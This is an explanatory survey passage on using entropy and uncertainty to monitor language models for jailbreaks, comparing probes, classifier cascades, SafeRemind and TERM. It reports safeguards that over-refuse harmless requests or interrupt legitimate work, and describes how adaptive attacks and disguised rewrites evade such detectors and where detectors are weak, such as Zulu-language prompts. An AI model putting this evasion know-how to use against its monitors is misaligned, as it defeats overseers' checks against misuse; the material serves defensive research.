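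Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system of this kind at Anthropic. A linear probe reads hidden states from every exchange as Claude writes, and sends exchanges with a high harm score to a classifier built from a smaller Claude model. The final score combines the two:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

The researchers ran the system on real traffic for a month without letting it affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the complete system would have refused 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the January 2026 system adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for its predecessor.

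Combining the scores helped because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. Two classifiers agreed more closely, and combining them helped less. Perhaps the best argument for including uncertainty in a monitor is that even a weak score is useful if it catches attacks the other scores miss. In Tehabsim's tests on Llama 3, perplexity caught every suffix attack at the 5% target, while the linear probe caught none.

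Using output uncertainty as the only first stage would be riskier. Decision entropy is low for jailbreak prompts that almost always work, so a monitor that escalated only high-entropy requests could fail to send the most reliable jailbreaks to the classifier. Escalating low-entropy requests too would not solve this, because it would also send the classifier most harmless questions, for which the model's decision is nearly certain.

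Google DeepMind tested another kind of cascade, which uses the detector's uncertainty. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set two thresholds on a probe that looks for requests to help with cyberattacks. The system passes requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the higher one, and sends those in between to another language model. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, at roughly one-fiftieth the cost of sending everything to Flash, although the error bars were wide.

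The probe's uncertainty is about whether the request is harmful, whereas entropy measures how spread out the model's possible replies are. The model's next words can be highly predictable even when the probe's uncertainty is high, and an open-ended request for a poem can produce high entropy while the probe's uncertainty stays low. The success of this cascade is therefore not evidence for the measures in the table of monitoring points.

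### Acting on entropy while the model writes

Some defences use entropy to decide when to change the generation process, without classifying the request. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeRemind, which is designed for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. At the end of a line of reasoning, SafeRemind computes the entropy of the next token. If the entropy is below a threshold, it inserts a phrase that reminds the model to consider whether the request is safe. It stops after a fixed number of reminders.

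The researchers chose low entropy because of a pattern in the models' reasoning. Average entropy was 1.30 just before a model spontaneously generated text questioning whether a request was safe, compared with 1.45 before harmful passages, 1.48 before safe ones and 1.55 before neutral ones. They interpret low entropy as a point where the model has settled on a line of reasoning, whether safe or harmful, and a reminder might redirect it.

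In the researchers' tests on harmful requests from HarmBench, SafeRemind raised the share of DeepSeek-R1 7B's replies judged safe by a safety classifier from 45.0% to 90.5%. This improvement doesn't by itself show that low entropy is the right trigger, since reminders at other moments might also help. Entropy also differs only slightly before harmful and safe passages, which suggests it would distinguish them poorly. Elsewhere, the researchers describe the same trigger as a sign of conflict between harmful intent and safety constraints, which is hard to reconcile with their account of low entropy as confidence.

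TERM, short for "target-free entropy-guided residual modulation", intervenes when entropy rises. It uses attention entropy, the measure of how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens. Dang and colleagues first compute a baseline from the end of the prompt. While the model writes, they compare the attention entropy over recent tokens with this baseline, subtract a small margin and convert the difference into an activation ηₜ between 0 and 1. A running average smooths it:

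Cₜ = ρCₜ₋₁ + (1 − ρ)ηₜ,

where ρ determines how much weight earlier steps keep. The program then multiplies the update from one layer of the network by

ωₜ = 1 − βCₜ,

where β sets the strength of the intervention and ωₜ can't fall below −1. If β is 2, a C of 0.25 halves the update, and a C of 0.75 reverses its direction and halves its size.

On Llama 3.1 8B, TERM raised the average share of attacks the model resisted from 38.1% to 97.0% and lowered refusals of harmless requests from 5.6% to 1.4%. With TERM, the model ran at 94.3% of its normal speed. The gains were much smaller on some other models, such as Qwen3 8B, where resistance rose from 66.7% to 68.4%. On Qwen3 14B, refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.9% to 7.4%.

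Without the prompt baseline for comparison, Llama still resisted 93.7% of attacks but refused 77.8% of the harmless requests. The raw level of attention entropy is therefore a poor guide to harm, but its change from the prompt to the reply helps TERM avoid interfering with harmless requests.

SafeRemind responds to low entropy and TERM to rising entropy, which is consistent because they measure different distributions. SafeRemind uses the model's distribution over possible next tokens, while TERM uses its distribution of attention over tokens already in the text. A model can spread its attention over 50 earlier tokens and still be 99% sure of the next one, which would give high attention entropy and low next-token entropy. SafeRemind uses entropy to choose when to insert a reminder, and TERM uses it to set the strength of an intervention, rather than to label requests as harmful.

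### Attackers who know the detector

The results so far mostly come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Chen and colleagues also tested an attack on Vicuna 7B that was optimised against their complete method, with full access to the model. The detector's AUROC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.79 to 0.86 for four types of ordinary attack. The ordinary attacks came from other families, so the difference doesn't measure exactly how much knowledge of the detector helped. But the result shows that an attacker who knows how the detector works can make it useless.

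When the researchers optimised the same kind of attack on Llama 2 or Guanaco and then used it on Vicuna, the AUROC was about 0.9. They conclude that the detector still works in more practical settings, where attackers don't have the model's parameters, and suggest keeping the detection method secret. Secrecy gives only limited protection, because an attacker who can see which requests the system blocks can keep adjusting their requests. The transfer test doesn't cover this kind of attack.

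Confidence-based detectors may be especially easy to evade, because a more effective attack can also produce higher first-token confidence. Evading a classifier that reads the text often makes the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two disguises that had got past earlier classifiers, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker who evaded a confidence threshold might avoid this loss.

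Adaptive attackers are a serious problem for classifiers and probes too. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 2.4% of harmful requests in published jailbreak formats, but 42.5% after a language model had rewritten each request once to disguise it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 8.7% and 20.7%, respectively. The researchers say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

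A monitor therefore needs testing by people who are trying to beat it. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one attack that obtained detailed answers to most of the eight target questions, but none that worked on all eight. Experts outside the programme completely broke an earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. No uncertainty-based monitor seems to have had a comparable test.

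### Who gets the false alarms

An overall false-positive rate can hide large differences between users. Suppose 2% of harmless requests are in languages with little training data, and an entropy monitor flags 40% of those and 3% of the rest. The overall rate is 3.7%, which meets a 5% target. But users of those languages have harmless requests flagged about 13 times as often as everyone else, and their requests account for about a fifth of all false alarms.

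These numbers are invented, but there is good reason to expect such differences, because rare languages, specialist topics such as rare diseases, and open-ended requests for stories or opinions can all raise entropy in harmless prompts. Studies of uncertainty-based jailbreak detectors have mostly reported results for all harmless prompts combined, so the size of these differences is unknown.

Detectors of harmful content have a similar problem with specialist topics. Kramár and colleagues' probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests but 6.7% of harmless questions about computer security. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% and 14.1%, respectively. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did. These detectors make mistakes on subjects close to the ones they guard against, whereas an entropy monitor could burden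 people whose requests are unrelated to anything dangerous.

A developer could set a higher threshold for languages in which the model is usually uncertain. This would reduce false alarms, but it would also make attacks in those languages harder to catch. In Tehabsim and colleagues' tests, 8 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model already caught fewer than 20% of the prompts in the Zulu attack family at the 5% target, even though their AUROC for that family was at least 0.85. Sending uncertain requests to a classifier that understands the language would be fairer than refusing them and safer than raising the threshold.

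### Recalibration when the model changes

Uncertainty scores depend on the model, its training and its settings, so the developer has to measure them again after each update, for harmless traffic and for each attack family. Attacks can produce higher uncertainty than harmless prompts on one model and lower uncertainty on another.

A strict target for the false-positive rate requires a large sample of harmless prompts. A threshold with a false-positive rate of 0.05% flags one harmless prompt in 2,000, so a sample of 1,000 may contain none above the threshold. In a sample of 200,000, about 100 would be above it, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 20% of its value.

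Real traffic also contains attacks. If one request in a thousand is an attack, attacks make up 0.1% of traffic, twice the 0.05% that the developer wants to flag. Treating the whole sample as harmless would set the threshold too high, so people need to check the highest-scoring prompts and remove the attacks. A sensible last check is to run the new monitor on live traffic without letting it block anything, as Cunningham and colleagues did.

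### What the laboratories use

The monitors that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described in 2026 are designed to detect harmful content or behavior, not uncertainty. Anthropic's combination of a probe and a classifier protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has a new set of classifiers, which Anthropic describes as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse, including jailbreak attempts, and prevent the main model from responding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the version for general use has safeguards against certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

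OpenAI combines the model's own refusals with classifiers and later review. With GPT-5.6 it added activation classifiers, which read the model's internal state, to detect when the model is helping with a cyberattack. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also uses classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorized behavior and can stop it automatically. This monitoring covers all external use of the model with tools and has what OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* calls a "significant compute cost". OpenAI warns that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

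OpenAI also uses small, fast classifiers to choose content for a slower model, which reasons about whether the content breaks a policy, according to its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*. In some cases the slower model runs in the background so the user doesn't have to wait, and OpenAI can still intervene if the model detects unsafe content.

Google DeepMind's research informed the probes that now check for misuse in Gemini. Of these accounts, only Google DeepMind's describes using uncertainty. It does so in an experimental cascade, and the uncertainty is the probe's rather than the language model's. Neither Cunningham and colleagues nor OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists the entropy of the model's output among the signals. Laboratories have reasons not to publish every detail of their monitors, so they could be using entropy without saying so.

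Uncertainty has no visible role, perhaps because a developer with access to hidden states would save almost no computation by using entropy instead of a probe trained to recognise harm. The main attraction of uncertainty is that the model computes the token probabilities anyway, but it also computes the hidden states that a probe reads. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe covering every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. Entropy could be more useful to a company that builds on someone else's model and receives token probabilities but no hidden states.
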